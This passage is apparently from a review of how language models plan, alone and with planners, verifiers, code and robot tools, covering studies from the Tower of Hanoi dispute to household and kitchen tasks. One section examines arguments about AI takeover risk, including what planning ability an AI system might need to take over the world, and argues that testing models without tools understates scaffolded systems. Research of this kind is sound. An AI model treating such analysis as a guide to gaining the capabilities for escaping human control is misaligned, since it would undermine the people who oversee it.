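Amonkar and colleagues reduced solver-like reasoning on two types of scheduling problem by replacing the people, times and places in the prompt with placeholders such as `Person1` and `T1`, and supplying the real values only when the program ran. GPT-OSS and Qwen wrote 97% fewer tokens of this reasoning. Their accuracy did not fall, and may have risen slightly. Warning the models not to solve the problem themselves reduced such reasoning by only about a quarter.

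The two models wrote equally good programs when placeholders kept them from working out the answer first, so describing these problems didn't depend on solving them. The test covered only two fairly simple kinds of scheduling, in which a problem's structure separates cleanly from its values.

### The Tower of Hanoi dispute

In June 2025, Shojaee, Mirzadeh and colleagues at Apple reported in *The Illusion of Thinking* that reasoning models failed completely on puzzles above a certain size. They tested the models without tools on four puzzles, including the Tower of Hanoi, where a tower of n discs takes at least 2ⁿ − 1 moves. With extended reasoning, Claude 3.7 Sonnet solved five discs (31 moves) almost every time, but it almost never solved eight or more (at least 255 moves). DeepSeek-R1 and o3-mini also failed, at different sizes.

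Shojaee and colleagues thought two results showed that the models' failures were not just due to a lack of room to write out the answer. As the puzzles neared the size at which the models failed, the models wrote less reasoning, although they had plenty of tokens left. The models also failed at about the same size when the prompt included the full solution method. Carrying out a known method should be much easier than discovering one, so the researchers concluded that the models were bad at following exact steps.

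Within days, Lawsen (2025) replied in *The Illusion of the Illusion of Thinking*, much of it written by the model Claude Opus. Lawsen argued that the test had measured whether models could write out long answers instead of whether they could reason. At about ten tokens per move, a solution for 12 discs takes 41,000 tokens and one for 13 takes 82,000, which exceeds the limit of 64,000. Lawsen also quoted a model that stopped partway through to keep its answer from getting too long.

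The token limit doesn't explain the failures at eight discs, where the whole answer takes about 2,600 tokens. Lawsen acknowledged that models failed well before the limit, and suggested that they misjudged how much room they had. *Limits of Emergent Reasoning of Large Language Models in Agentic Frameworks* (2025) found no truncated answers from Claude 3.7 Sonnet and two DeepSeek models, which weakens explanations based on length. Shojaee and colleagues also found that Claude 3.7 Sonnet made more than 100 correct moves on 10 discs but made its first wrong move before move 50 on 12 discs, which a decision to stop early wouldn't explain.

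Lawsen was right that another of the puzzles, in which pairs of people cross a river by boat, has no solution with six or more pairs and a boat that holds three. Shojaee and colleagues counted every attempt at these versions as a failure, so those results should be thrown out. But Claude 3.7 Sonnet also failed with three pairs, a version that can be solved in only 11 moves.

Lawsen then asked several models to write a Lua program that solves the Tower of Hanoi with 15 discs, instead of listing the 32,767 moves it takes. Claude 3.7 Sonnet, Claude Opus 4, o3 and Gemini 2.5 (all 2025) reportedly did this with "very high accuracy" in fewer than 5,000 tokens. Lawsen ran too few trials to give a reliable success rate and published none.

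Even so, the result is easy to believe, because the program is a few lines long and appears in many programming textbooks. For the same reason, it is weak evidence about whether the models could have devised the method. The two experiments are consistent. Shojaee and colleagues showed that giving models the method didn't help, and Lawsen showed that they could already write it down. The models of early 2025 couldn't reliably carry out hundreds of steps in text, whereas a computer running the program carries them out perfectly.

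The collapse therefore shows a weakness in those models when they work without tools, but it doesn't stop a system that can run code. The collapse at that length was also temporary, since GPT-5 produced a 1,729-step plan in Miconic later in 2025.

### General programs for less familiar tasks

A harder test is whether models can write general programs for planning domains that have no textbook solution. Chen, Zenn and colleagues (2025), in *Language Models For Generalised PDDL Planning*, gave models the PDDL domain file and two small tasks, and asked for a Python program that would work on any task in the domain. DeepSeek-R1, Gemini 2.0 Flash and Gemini 2.5 Flash (all 2025) each wrote ten programs per domain. The researchers kept the one that did best on ten small training tasks and used no language model after that.

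The program receives the current state and a list of the actions possible in it, and chooses one. If a bug makes it choose something not on the list, the surrounding software picks a possible action at random. This repeats until the program reaches the goal or time runs out. Every plan found this way is valid, so the method is sound relative to the domain file. It isn't complete, because the program may keep revisiting the same states and never reach the goal.

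In *Classical Planning with LLM-Generated Heuristics*, Corrêa, Pereira and Seipp (2025) had models write only the heuristics, the estimates of distance to the goal that guide a planner's search. The models wrote 25 for each domain, and the researchers kept the one that did best on training tasks. An ordinary search program then did the planning. A bad heuristic can slow the search but can't make it return an invalid plan.

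DeepSeek-R1's heuristic for Blocksworld gives only a rough estimate of how many actions remain. It adds 1 for each block that isn't yet where the goal requires, plus 2 for every block on top of that one. In the five-block puzzle that GPT-4 failed, b1 contributes 9, b4 contributes 5 and b3 contributes 3, for a total of 17, although 12 actions are enough. The estimate is still useful because it falls as the arm uncovers the blocks that have to move.

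Both groups used tasks from the 2023 planning competition, with 90 test tasks per domain and 30 minutes per task. The table gives the number of tasks solved. The third column covers a version of Chen and colleagues' system that uses either the general program alone or a search guided by model-written code, depending on which did better in training.

| Domain | General program | General program or search | Search with R1's heuristic | LAMA |
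|---|---|---|---|---|
| Blocksworld | 90 | 90 | 66 | 61 |
| Childsnack | 11 | 19 | 22 | 35 |
| Ferry | 90 | 90 | not tested | 68 |
| Floortile | 0 | 2 | 4 | 11 |
| Miconic | 90 | 90 | 90 | 90 |
| Rovers | 12 | 35 | 32 | 67 |
| Satellite | 90 | 90 | not tested | 89 |
| Sokoban | 0 | 34 | 30 | 40 |
| Spanner | 90 | 90 | 70 | 30 |
| Transport | 90 | 90 | 59 | 66 |
| Total | 563 of 900 | 630 of 900 | 373 of 720 | 557 of 900 |

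The general programs nearly tied with the planner LAMA overall, but they solved every task in six domains and very few in the other four. In Blocksworld or Transport, a simple method works at any size, so once the model has found it, adding blocks or packages makes little difference. Sokoban has no known simple method. A program that didn't search solved none of the Sokoban tasks, while one that did solved about a third.

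Plan quality suffered in some domains. In Transport, the general programs' plans delivered every package, but Chen and colleagues found that they sometimes cost up to 100 times as much as LAMA's, partly because the programs made random moves and then undid them.

When Chen and colleagues replaced all names with symbols such as `p2` and `o1`, the general programs still solved every task in Ferry, Miconic and Spanner, but did much worse in Blocksworld and Satellite. Meaningful names evidently helped the models find some of the methods.

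Corrêa and colleagues' total of 373 solved tasks is more impressive when compared with the results of other heuristics. In the same slow Python planner, which was built for teaching, the standard FF heuristic solved 243 tasks, and search without a heuristic solved 120. Even in a fast C++ planner, the best of six standard heuristics solved 324. A machine-learning system that learned a separate heuristic for each domain solved 371. DeepSeek-R1's 200 heuristics cost about six dollars in total.

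Later results allow a rough comparison with direct planning by the same model. In the competition-style test, DeepSeek-R1 solved 44% of new tasks from the same eight domains by planning directly. The heuristics it wrote solved 52% of the older tasks. The two sets seem about equally hard, since LAMA solved 57% of the new tasks and 56% of the old ones. The gain is modest, but the heuristics needed only 25 answers from the model per domain, regardless of the number of tasks, while direct planning needs a long answer for each task.

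The approach also extends beyond classical planning. *Successor-Generator Planning with LLM-generated Heuristics* (2025) applied it to tasks with numerical quantities, where it often matched the best planners for such tasks.

### Coding agents and robots

In all these experiments, the model wrote code but didn't choose how to test it. A coding agent is a language model that can also run programs, look at the results and decide what to try next. *Coding Agents for Generalized Task and Motion Planning Problems* (Merler, Li and colleagues, 2026) tested three of them on simulated robots. Task and motion planning combines choosing which object to move with working out how the arm should move it. A sensible sequence of actions can still fail if, for example, the gripper doesn't fit between two boxes.

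Merler and colleagues tested seven methods in 28 environments, with five runs of each method per environment. In each run, an agent received a description of the task and access to the simulator, but not to its source code, and could spend up to 20 dollars developing a program. The researchers then froze the program and ran it on 100 new cases, with 60 seconds for each. In total, they tested 980 programs over 98,000 episodes.

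Planners already existed for 16 of the environments, with descriptions of actions and movement skills that experts had written by hand. These planners succeeded in 47% of cases. On the same 16 environments, Codex with GPT-6 Astra (2026) succeeded in 95%, Claude Code with Opus 5 (2026) in 82%, and Codex with GPT-5.6 Sol (2026) in 56%.

The agents did better partly because they could practise in advance on cases of the same kind, whereas a planner starts afresh on every case. The practice made their programs fast. On the 14 environments with planners and a varying number of objects, Opus 5's programs took 2.1 seconds of computation per case and Astra's took 0.5, compared with 29 for the planners. A longer time limit would probably have narrowed the gap in success.

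Merler and colleagues also tested how much the freedom to experiment contributed. In one condition, Opus 5 wrote a program once. In another, it could revise the program after a fixed form of feedback, such as an error message or the number identifying a failed case. The table shows average success rates for some of the environments, including those with the largest improvement and the main failures.

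| Environment | Opus 5, once | Opus 5, fixed feedback | Opus 5 as an agent | Astra as an agent | Planner |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3D Transport | 0% | 5% | 99% | 78% | 63% |
| 3D Base Motion | 0% | 100% | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| Tossing | 0% | 0% | 99% | 96% | 77% |
| Blocked | 0% | 0% | 38% | 99% | 74% |
| Sweep Into Drawer | 0% | 0% | 0% | 72% | 0% |

Over all 28 environments, Opus 5 averaged about 7% when it wrote the code once, 28% with fixed feedback and 74% as an agent. Besides letting the agent experiment, Merler and colleagues set its extended thinking high, while they turned extended thinking off in the first two conditions. That favored the agent, but the first two conditions had the advantage of including the simulator's full source code. The study can't separate the effects of these differences. When the agent also had the source code, it averaged 84%, which is 56 points higher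 than with fixed feedback. Extended thinking may account for part of that gap.

Judging by the records of the agents' work, experiments plausibly mattered a great deal. In an environment with a shelf, Opus 5 needed an exact description of how the robot's arm was mounted, but the simulator reported only the positions of objects. Opus 5 had the arm hold a cube, moved the arm through several positions and used the cube's location to correct its own model of the arm. The average error fell from 38.9 to 1.8 millimetres. In Blocked, where the robot has to fetch a block obstructed by other blocks, GPT-5.6 Sol added a fallback that fetched a similar block from a distant table. This one change raised its program's success rate from 15% to 56%.

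Some strategies were new to the researchers, who take this as evidence that the models weren't simply recalling published solutions. But the researchers couldn't rule out that the models had seen the benchmarks' code in training.

None of these programs has the guarantee that a sound planner has, and their quality varied from run to run. The five programs Opus 5 wrote for the shelf task had success rates ranging from 0% to 100%. One never identified which shelf the cubes belonged on.

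Misunderstood goals also limited Astra, the strongest agent. In one environment, the robot had to sort cubes into bins, and Astra had to infer each cube's correct bin from rewards and images. Its programs assigned bins based on the order in which the simulator listed the cubes. This worked with four cubes but failed every time with twenty. When Astra could read the source code, its programs looked up each cube's bin directly, and the average success rate rose from 43% to 95%.

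## Do the model's own failures limit the whole system?

Several of the systems described so far solved tasks that the model inside them could not solve alone. GPT-4 (2023) solved 24 of 140 tasks by planning directly, and 97 when it wrote the problem files and a planner did the search. Results like this conflict with an argument that sounds reasonable:

1. The bare model fails at a certain kind of task.
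2. The system contains that model.
3. So the system fails at that kind of task too.

A model's failures limit the whole system only if the model still has to perform the step at which it fails, a condition that usually goes unstated. GPT-4's trouble keeping track of blocks does no harm when a planner does the search, because GPT-4 no longer has to track them. Its failure to describe how Floortile's tiles connect did carry over to the system, because GPT-4 still had to write the description. To predict whether a failure will carry over, one has to know which step the model gets wrong and which part of the system performs that step.

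### The inference in arguments about risk

Nobody seems to have stated this inference outright for systems with planners or other tools, but some published reassurances about AI risk come close. The closest is a University of Bath press release, *AI poses no existential threat to humanity* (2024), about a study by researchers from Bath and the Technical University of Darmstadt. They tested language models on tasks the models had not seen before, and concluded that the models' seemingly new abilities came from memory, skill with language, and following the instructions and examples in a prompt. According to the press release, the models therefore "remain inherently controllable, predictable and safe". Harish Tayyar Madabushi, one of the researchers, said the tests showed there was no basis for the fear that larger models "might acquire hazardous abilities including reasoning and planning".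 His colleague Iryna Gurevych was more careful, saying "our results do not mean that AI is not a threat at all".

Tayyar Madabushi (2025), in *Large language models are not an existential threat to humanity*, repeated the argument for policymakers. He also advised users to give models explicit instructions and examples, because models need them for complex tasks. A scaffold can add both to every prompt automatically, so a finding about what models can't do without instructions is weak evidence about a scaffolded system. Later results have also weakened the factual premise. According to the press release, these models were highly unlikely to gain complex reasoning skills, but by 2026 Gemini 3.1 Pro planned about as well as the best classical planners on competition-style tasks.

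Yann LeCun, then Meta's chief AI scientist, told TIME in January 2024 that language models "can't plan anything other than things they've been trained on". In the same interview he called the idea of existential risk from AI "preposterous" because, he said, intelligent systems won't want to dominate people unless somebody builds in that goal. That reason doesn't depend on how well the systems plan, though readers could easily connect the two claims, especially since TechSpot later reported similar remarks of his side by side.

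Baum (2024), in *Assessing the Risk of Takeover Catastrophe from Large Language Models*, most explicitly compares the characteristics of language models with those an AI system may need to take over the world. One of these is "strategizing", which means planning for distant goals in complex environments with intelligent opponents. He concludes that the models of the time "appear to fall well short of what may be needed for takeover catastrophe". Because the list is about systems and the evidence is about models, another component could in principle supply what the model lacks. A classical planner couldn't supply strategizing, however, because it assumes that nothing is hidden and every action has one outcome. Baum also warns that the characteristics may be neither necessary nor sufficient for takeover, and recommends watching for changes in later models.

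A more recent assessment concerns whole systems. Axios' *Here's how AI could kill us all* (2026) reports that, according to the 2026 International AI Safety Report, today's systems can't cause humanity to lose control. The article lists long-term autonomous planning among the abilities that would first have to improve greatly. Testing a model without tools can't determine how close a system with tools is to that point.

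### What the theory shows

The best-known result about the difficulty of planning applies to every planner, not just language models, so it doesn't make it safer to infer the whole system's limits from the model's failures. In *The Computational Complexity of Propositional STRIPS Planning*, Bylander (1994) proved that deciding whether a STRIPS task has a solution is PSPACE-complete. STRIPS tasks are the basic kind of classical planning task, in which each action makes some facts true and others false. A program can decide whether one has a solution using memory that grows only polynomially with the size of the task, but the problem is at least as hard as any other that can be solved within such a limit.

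A program can find out whether a plan exists with moderate memory by repeatedly splitting the possible plan in half. A task with n facts has at most 2ⁿ states, and a shortest plan never visits a state twice, so it has fewer than 2ⁿ steps. The program tries every state as a possible halfway point, then checks each half the same way. After n halvings only single steps remain, so the program has to remember only about n states at a time. With 30 facts, the plan could have up to a billion steps, but the program would need to remember only about 30 states. Trying all the halfway points can take a long time, however. Bylander showed that planning is as hard as the other problems in this class by turning each possible step of a memory-limited computer into a planning action.

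Bylander stresses that his results hold whatever method a planner uses. They apply equally to a bare model, a classical planner and a scaffolded system, so they are no reason to expect one to fail where another succeeds. They also concern the hardest cases, and Bylander notes that a slightly modified version of Blocksworld is easy.

Kambhampati and colleagues' argument about fixed computation per token does apply specifically to language models. They imagine asking a model whether a theorem follows from a set of logical statements. A theorem prover can run forever on some questions of this kind, but a model that answers only "yes" or "no" takes no longer on a hard question than on an easy one of the same length.

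This argument is convincing for one-word answers but not for reasoning models, which can write more on harder questions. Kambhampati and colleagues anticipated this objection and replied that prompting or training a model to work step by step changes the original prompt or training. That is true, but developers are free to make that change.

The argument still applies to searching that a model does in writing, because the number of tokens limits how many states it can consider. If a model spends 50 tokens on each state, an allowance of 65,536 tokens covers about 1,300 states, while a planner can search through millions. A model without a planner therefore has to find a method that avoids most of the search. A model with access to a planner needs tokens only to describe the task and call the planner, which can run for as long as the user allows.

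Jiang and colleagues quantify this difference. With n objects and statements that relate up to r of them, there are on the order of nʳ possible facts, and because each can be true or false, on the order of 2 to the power nʳ combinations. For 100 blocks, that gives about 10,000 possible facts of the form "this block is on that one" and up to 2¹⁰⁰⁰⁰ combinations, although most are physically impossible. A translator only has to pick out the right facts, while a direct planner has to search the combinations for a plan. That search is still hard when an external planner does it, as the time-outs on Jiang and colleagues' larger tasks showed.

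Another result suggests that there is no limit in principle on what a system can compute. A model that can read only a limited amount of text at once is a fairly weak computer by itself. Schuurmans (2023), in *Memory Augmented Large Language Models are Computationally Universal*, connected Google's Flan-U-PaLM 540B (2022) to an external memory and made it imitate a universal Turing machine, a simple device that can carry out any computation given enough time and memory. The machine has 15 internal states and reads and writes ones and zeros on a long tape.

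Schuurmans wrote a prompt for each internal state. The surrounding program inserts the symbol at the current position on the tape, and the model answers with the symbol to write, the direction to move and the next prompt to use. In state A, for example, if the symbol is 0, the model should leave it as 0, move right and switch to the prompt for state B. The program stores the results and sends the next prompt. Schuurmans proved that the imitation was exact by checking all 29 possible cases.

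This shows that a bounded model doesn't set a fixed limit on what the system around it can compute, though the proof assumes unlimited memory and time. It shows much less about planning ability, because a person wrote the program and the model only had to apply its rules, which a table with 29 entries could also have done. Schuurmans also found the model's behaviour brittle and could not get it to follow if-then-else instructions reliably.

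Schuurmans, Dai and Zanini (2024), in *Autoregressive Large Language Models are Computationally Universal*, later removed the separate memory. They used Gemini 1.5 Pro (2024) with a prompt that made it apply 2,027 rules correctly. The model adds its output to the end of a growing text and reads from a point that moves forward through that text, so the text serves as memory. People don't normally run language models this way, and the researchers again supplied the rules.

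### What can still limit the system

Theory doesn't settle the matter, so the answer depends on which jobs the model still has and how well it does them. The system can fail if the model misdescribes the task. Huang and colleagues give an example from a delivery domain with three airports and several other places. The model correctly wrote that a plane can fly only between airports, but it inferred which places were airports from where the plane started, instead of using the list of airports in the task. It then said that a possible flight was impossible. The model was answering a question about the task, not writing PDDL, but if it made the same mistake in a PDDL problem file, the file wouldn't identify the other airports as airports, and even a perfect planner would find no way to fly a package to them.

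A verifier also can't help a model that never proposes a good plan. In the Sussman anomaly, block C is on A, B is on the table, and the goal is to have A on B and B on C. The solution is to put C on the table, then B on C, then A on B. Suppose a model always completes one part of the goal before starting on the other, and never undoes it. If it puts A on B first, B is covered and can't move onto C. If it puts B on C first, A is stuck under both of them. The verifier will reject every plan the model proposes, however many times it tries, though detailed feedback might get the model to change its approach.

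In other cases the tool would work but the model doesn't use it. Suppose a model can solve 60 of 100 tasks alone and could solve the other 40 with a planner. If it calls the planner for only 10 of those 40, the system solves 70. The programs that only printed an answer the model had already worked out are similar, because they left the computer nothing to search.

Either the model or the tool can fail by running out of budget. When Huang and colleagues asked Gemma 4 12B to write search programs, 51% of its calls used up the full allowance of 32,768 reasoning tokens, and for 35% of the questions it never produced a program that ran. A planner that searches blindly at 100,000 states per second could cover every arrangement of ten blocks in about ten minutes, but eleven blocks have 824 million arrangements, which would take more than two hours. Heuristics let a planner solve larger problems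 before it runs out of time, but large enough problems can still exceed its limit.

### Evidence that model weaknesses carry over

Models that plan better also tend to translate better. In the experiment by Jiang and colleagues, Gemini 3 Flash and DeepSeek V4 Flash could solve some five-block tasks directly. Qwen2.5-Coder-32B showed no such ability, and its translations also became unreliable on the largest tasks. Poor planning is therefore some reason to expect worse translations from a model.

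However, a model's planning ability is only loosely connected to its translating ability. Gemini 3 Flash translated every task correctly, even at sizes where it planned badly, and Qwen's translations became reliable once the surrounding program gave it one sentence at a time. The two abilities may tend to improve together because both depend on general skills, such as keeping track of long texts.

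In a July 2026 study, Huang and colleagues tested more directly whether outside help can make up for a weakness. The weaker of the two planning abilities they studied was working out which situations can ever arise and what every plan must pass through.

In one condition, the models worked inside OpenCode, a program that lets a language model act as an agent. They could read and write files but not run code. They had to keep lists of the situations they had checked, those they still had to explore, the dead ends and the possible answers. Seven of the eight models that could use this setup were no more accurate overall than with ordinary written reasoning. Qwen3.5-27B got 62% of the questions right with written reasoning and 54% with the files. On the quarter of questions that depended most on the weaker ability, it got 1% right with the files.

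The files only stored what the model wrote, so we can't conclude from this result that tools don't help. The model still had to work out each new situation itself, and it could record a wrong conclusion as easily as a right one. A planner works out those situations for the model. Huang and colleagues also say the result doesn't show that every form of tool use must fail.

The researchers then handed over the work in stages. First, Qwen3.5-27B wrote a program to explore the possible situations, and a computer ran it. Next, the researchers supplied correct results, but not the final answer, from a separate program that was based on the planner Fast Downward and worked from the correct PDDL. The table gives the share of questions answered correctly.

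| What the question is about | Written reasoning | Model writes the search program | Model receives correct search results |
|---|---|---|---|
| Which facts can ever become true | 56.9% | 35.4% | 70.0% |
| What every successful plan must make true | 53.8% | 22.3% | 52.3% |
| Which actions can ever become possible | 6.9% | 7.7% | 10.0% |

For the first kind of question, correct search results raised accuracy by 13 points, but having the model write the search program lowered it by 21. Most of the programs' failures came from errors in how the model represented or explored the task, not from time limits. Whenever a program reached the right result, the model reported it correctly. So the model's weakness at solving the task partly carried over to describing it. The test was harder than ordinary translate-then-solve, though, because the model had to write its own search program in Python instead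 of a file for an existing planner.

In the other two rows, even correct search results made little difference. This isn't surprising for landmarks, which are facts that every successful plan must make true, because a list of reachable facts doesn't show which of them are unavoidable. For the third kind of question, the supplied list was directly relevant to the answer, and the model still got only 10% right. A system can therefore fail because the model uses a tool's correct output poorly.

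Bad output can make a system perform worse than the model alone. When Huang and colleagues supplied an incomplete list for the first kind of question, accuracy fell from 55% to 37%. A list with errors chosen to support the wrong answer lowered accuracy by about 23 points compared with no list. Irrelevant text of the same length had no effect, so the loss came from the lists' content.

In the same experiment, deciding when to delegate was easy, and most of the difficulty was in having something reliable to delegate to. Huang and colleagues trained a simple classifier to decide, from the wording of a question, whether to supply outside search results. The system reached 63.3% accuracy overall with the classifier, the same as a version that was told the type of question, compared with 61.3% when it used written reasoning for every question. But when the system sent the questions about reachable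 situations and landmarks to programs the model had written, overall accuracy fell to 54.8%.

### Is it the model that plans?

When a system produces a good plan, it isn't obvious whether the model planned or only the system as a whole did. Kambhampati and colleagues distinguish knowing what goes into a plan from assembling its steps. By that distinction, the model alone doesn't plan in a translate-then-solve system, because the planner assembles the steps. In a propose-and-verify loop, the model assembles the plan and the verifier guarantees its correctness. When a model writes a general program for the Tower of Hanoi, it supplies a method and the computer carries out the moves.

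The language model can limit a system's performance even when an external planner does the planning. PDDLCoder's planner did all the searching, but changing the language model could take the system from solving nearly every task to solving none.

Schuurmans and colleagues wrote a second paper to address a weakness they saw in the 2023 proof, whose text-processing code could "offload computational responsibility from the language model". Their objection is fair if the question is what a language model can compute by itself. But which component found the steps doesn't matter to someone who wants to know whether a delivery plan will work, or whether a criminal could use a system to plan an attack.

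Whether the planner or the model deserves the credit does matter for predicting what happens when the parts change. If the planner assembles the plan, the system loses the ability when the planner is unavailable or its language can't express the task. If the model assembles it, the ability may carry over to tasks that no planner covers. For the same reason, withholding a tool reduces a risk only if the tool does essential work and people can't easily get it elsewhere, as they can with good classical planners, which are free to download.

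Training can also give the model an ability that previously required the whole system. Kambhampati and colleagues point out that plans that have passed sound critics make better training data than a model's unchecked output. A developer can run a model with a verifier, keep the plans that pass, and train the next model on them. That model may solve some of the same tasks without the verifier.

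## Does this work where nobody has written down the rules?

Most of the tests so far used tasks with exact rules and a program that could check every plan. In Blocksworld, for example, the arm never drops a block, and nobody moves the blocks while it works. Suppose a robot has to put an apple on a plate in a kitchen it has never seen. It doesn't know where the apple is, its grip may slip, and its arm can move to infinitely many positions. Somebody may walk in and close the fridge. If the robot breaks the plate, it can't try again.

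VAL can't certify a plan for this kitchen in advance, because nobody has a correct description of the kitchen to check the plan against.

### What a planner can represent

Planning researchers have formal methods for most of these difficulties, but each needs information that somebody has to supply.

| Difficulty | What a planner can do | What it needs |
|---|---|---|
| Hidden facts | Find a plan that works whatever the facts are, or one that branches on what the robot sees | Every possible starting state, and what each observation would reveal |
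| Uncertain effects | Prepare for every listed outcome, or weigh outcomes by probability | The full list of outcomes, and often their probabilities |
| Continuous quantities | Use a version of PDDL with numbers, or call geometric tools | The equations or the tools |
| Other people's reactions | Treat them as uncertain effects, or as moves in a game | A model of how people respond |
| Actions that can't be undone | Search for dead ends before acting | Rules accurate enough for the dead ends to appear in the search |

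A common framework for hidden facts and uncertain effects is the partially observable Markov decision process (POMDP). The planner keeps a belief, which gives each possible state s a probability based on the history h of everything it has done and seen:

b(s) = Pr(s | h)

Suppose the robot thinks the apple is in the fridge with probability 0.6 and on the counter with probability 0.4. It looks at the counter with a camera that would detect an apple there 90% of the time, and sees nothing. The probability that the apple is in the fridge rises to

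0.6 / (0.6 + 0.4 × 0.1) ≈ 0.94

This is easy for one apple. But ten objects that could each be in any of 15 places have about 577 billion possible arrangements, and a full belief gives each one a probability. Wang, Shi and colleagues (2025) point out in *Automated Penetration Testing with LLM Agents and Classical Planning* that POMDP planners for security testing need too much computation on large problems. The probabilities are also hard to estimate in the real world.

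Other people's reactions are probably the hardest to represent. Some POMDP planners include the responses of a network's defenders, but nobody can list everything a customer might say in a negotiation. Ordinary planning languages can already represent irreversible actions, such as a wrong push in Sokoban. These actions become dangerous when the rules are wrong, because the planner can't detect the dead end in advance and the system can't recover from it.

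### Substitutes for rules and checkers

If nobody can supply the rules, a language model can write them and correct them through experience. For the apple, the process has four steps:

1. The model writes a domain file and a problem file that include its guesses, such as that the apple is in the fridge.
2. A classical planner finds a plan for these files.
3. The robot follows the plan until an action fails or it sees something that contradicts the files.
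4. The model corrects the files, and the planner makes a new plan from the current situation.

The planner is still sound relative to the files, but the files are partly guesswork, so the plan may fail in the kitchen. The system corrects a mistake only if the robot encounters it.

A simulator lets the system try a plan before the robot moves, and reject it if the simulated robot fails. Somebody still has to write the rules, but in the simulator's code instead of PDDL. Passing this test guarantees only that the plan worked in the simulator, so the robot may still drop a real plate that is more slippery than the simulated one.

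The system can also act in the real environment, observe the result and choose the next action. It then doesn't rely on a description of the environment that may be wrong, but feedback comes only after each action, so nothing guarantees in advance that a plan will work. When the effects of actions are uncertain, a plan that worked once may fail the next time.

Finally, a model can judge whether a plan, or a photograph of the result, satisfies the request. This works for goals that no program can test, such as making a table look tidy, but the judge's approval doesn't guarantee that the plan is correct, and the judge may miss the same errors as the planner.

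### Guessing hidden facts or looking first

*Planning Commitment of LLM under Partial Observability* (Huang, Cao and colleagues, 2026) tests how models should deal with facts they can't see. In Coin Collector, the model has to reach a coin in one of nine rooms. It knows which room but not how the rooms connect. A cautious system uses only what it has observed, so it plans a short way ahead, looks around and plans again. A bold system guesses the missing connections, plans all the way to the coin, and replans when a move turns out to be impossible.

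In some runs, the bold system also received statistics, such as that one room was directly east of another in 86% of the floor plans. Each approach used either direct planning or translation into PDDL, where the model wrote both files. These are the results for Gemini 3 Flash (2025) on 100 tasks, with averages per task:

| Method | Solved | Failed attempts | Calls to the model |
|---|---|---|---|
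| Direct planning, cautious | 100% | 0.09 | 4.43 |
| Direct planning, bold | 99% | 2.69 | 3.68 |
| Direct planning, bold with statistics | 100% | 1.51 | 2.51 |
| Translation, cautious | 100% | 0.29 | 4.91 |
| Translation, bold | 100% | 2.89 | 3.90 |
| Translation, bold with statistics | 99% | 2.11 | 3.11 |

The success rates mean little here, because a simple program that always walked to the nearest unvisited room also solved all 100 tasks. The costs differ more. Let c be the cost of one call and F the cost of one failed attempt. With direct planning, the bold system with statistics costs 1.51F + 2.51c per task, and the cautious one costs 0.09F + 4.43c. The cautious system is cheaper when a failed attempt costs more than about 1.35 calls. Without the statistics, the threshold is about 0.3 calls.

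In Huang and colleagues' simulators, a rejected action changes nothing, so the model can always carry on. Most mistakes by a real robot would have worse consequences. Huang and colleagues recommend caution where failures are serious or irreversible, as in automating a laboratory procedure, but they haven't tested this in a laboratory.

The bold translators tended to treat likely connections as facts, partly because an ordinary PDDL file can't state that two rooms are probably connected. With the statistics, Gemini 3 Flash also more often contradicted facts it already had, which caused 0.79 failed attempts per task, compared with 0.47 without them. The statistics came from the test tasks themselves and were accurate. Inaccurate statistics could do more damage, but the experiment didn't include any.

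Translation was a disadvantage on household tasks. In this version of ALFWorld, a text-based household simulation, the model had to find an object and move it to a container in another room. The house had five rooms and 15 containers or surfaces, and the model started without knowing the layout or where most things were. It had up to 20 attempts at each of 100 tasks.

| Method | DeepSeek-Flash: solved | Failed attempts | Qwen3.8-27B: solved | Failed attempts |
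|---|---|---|---|---|
| Direct planning, cautious | 100% | 1.33 | 100% | 0.14 |
| Direct planning, bold | 98% | 2.83 | 100% | 2.67 |
| Translation, cautious | 63% | 11.58 | 30% | 5.29 |
| Translation, bold | 75% | 10.65 | 26% | 3.07 |

Translation had helped GPT-4 greatly when an expert supplied the rules, but here the model had to write the rules for opening, carrying and moving between rooms itself, and keep its files up to date as it explored. Even in Coin Collector, DeepSeek-Flash often failed to update its location. That mistake caused 1.52 of the 1.59 failed attempts per task when it translated cautiously. The household plans were short enough for the models to produce without a planner, so using one added chances for error and little benefit.

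### Choosing amounts from a continuous range

In *Means-Ends Analysis Helps LLMs Plan in Continuous-State Domains*, Li and Kingsford (2026) studied tasks where the rules are complete but nobody can list all the possible actions. A model has to mix liquids by pouring them between vessels, and it can pour any amount. Suppose one vessel holds a 20% solution, another holds a 60% solution, and the goal is one litre at 35%. If x is the amount from the weaker solution, then

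0.2x + 0.6(1 − x) = 0.35, so x = 0.625 litres

A search that tried only multiples of a tenth of a litre would miss this answer, so the model has to calculate the amount instead of choosing it from a list.

Li and Kingsford wrote a prompt based on means-ends analysis, a problem-solving method Allen Newell and Herbert Simon developed in the early years of AI. The model finds a difference between the current state and the goal, and proposes an action that would reduce it. If the action lacks an amount or a precondition, supplying it becomes a new subgoal. The model commits to the action only when nothing is missing, then lists the contents of every vessel.

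The test had 189 problems. In 53 of them, the liquids had to pass through an intermediate vessel whose mixture the model also had to choose. The table gives success rates for single attempts:

| Model | All problems, ordinary step-by-step prompt | All problems, means-ends prompt | Intermediate vessel, ordinary prompt | Intermediate vessel, means-ends prompt |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 (2026) | 77.8% | 94.5% | 33.3% | 87.4% |
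| Gemini 3 Flash (2025) | 65.6% | 82.0% | 16.4% | 50.9% |
| GPT-5.4 (2026) | 74.3% | 78.5% | 28.9% | 46.5% |
| Llama 3.3 70B (2024) | 26.6% | 40.6% | 15.1% | 15.1% |
| GPT-4o (2024) | 25.7% | 36.9% | 9.4% | 15.7% |

The means-ends prompt typically used 1.8 to 3.8 times as many tokens. The extra computation doesn't explain all of Claude Sonnet 4.6's gain, because with the ordinary prompt the model solved only 86.8% of the problems even when one correct attempt out of three was enough.

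The models worked alone, with extended thinking switched off so that it wouldn't interfere with the prompts. They could probably do better with it on. Li and Kingsford also excluded solvers on purpose, although a standard method called linear programming can find the amounts for the other 136 problems. Continuous quantities are therefore manageable when somebody knows the equations. In a real laboratory, pouring is inaccurate and liquids may react with each other, but the test included neither problem.

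### A robot in an unfamiliar kitchen

The apple task comes from Mishra, Degirmenci and colleagues (2026), in *TAMPAgent*, which combines hidden facts with continuous movements. The robot starts facing away from the apple and has no description of the room. TAMPAgent works in a loop:

1. The model looks through the robot's camera and writes down what it knows and what it suspects, such as "behind the penguin".
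2. It proposes a plan made of three kinds of action: looking for an object, picking it up and placing it.
3. A planner turns the plan into conditions. To pick up the apple, for example, the gripper needs a stable hold, the arm has to reach, and its path must be clear.
4. The model calls specialised tools to find a grip, an arm position and a path that meet the conditions for the next action.
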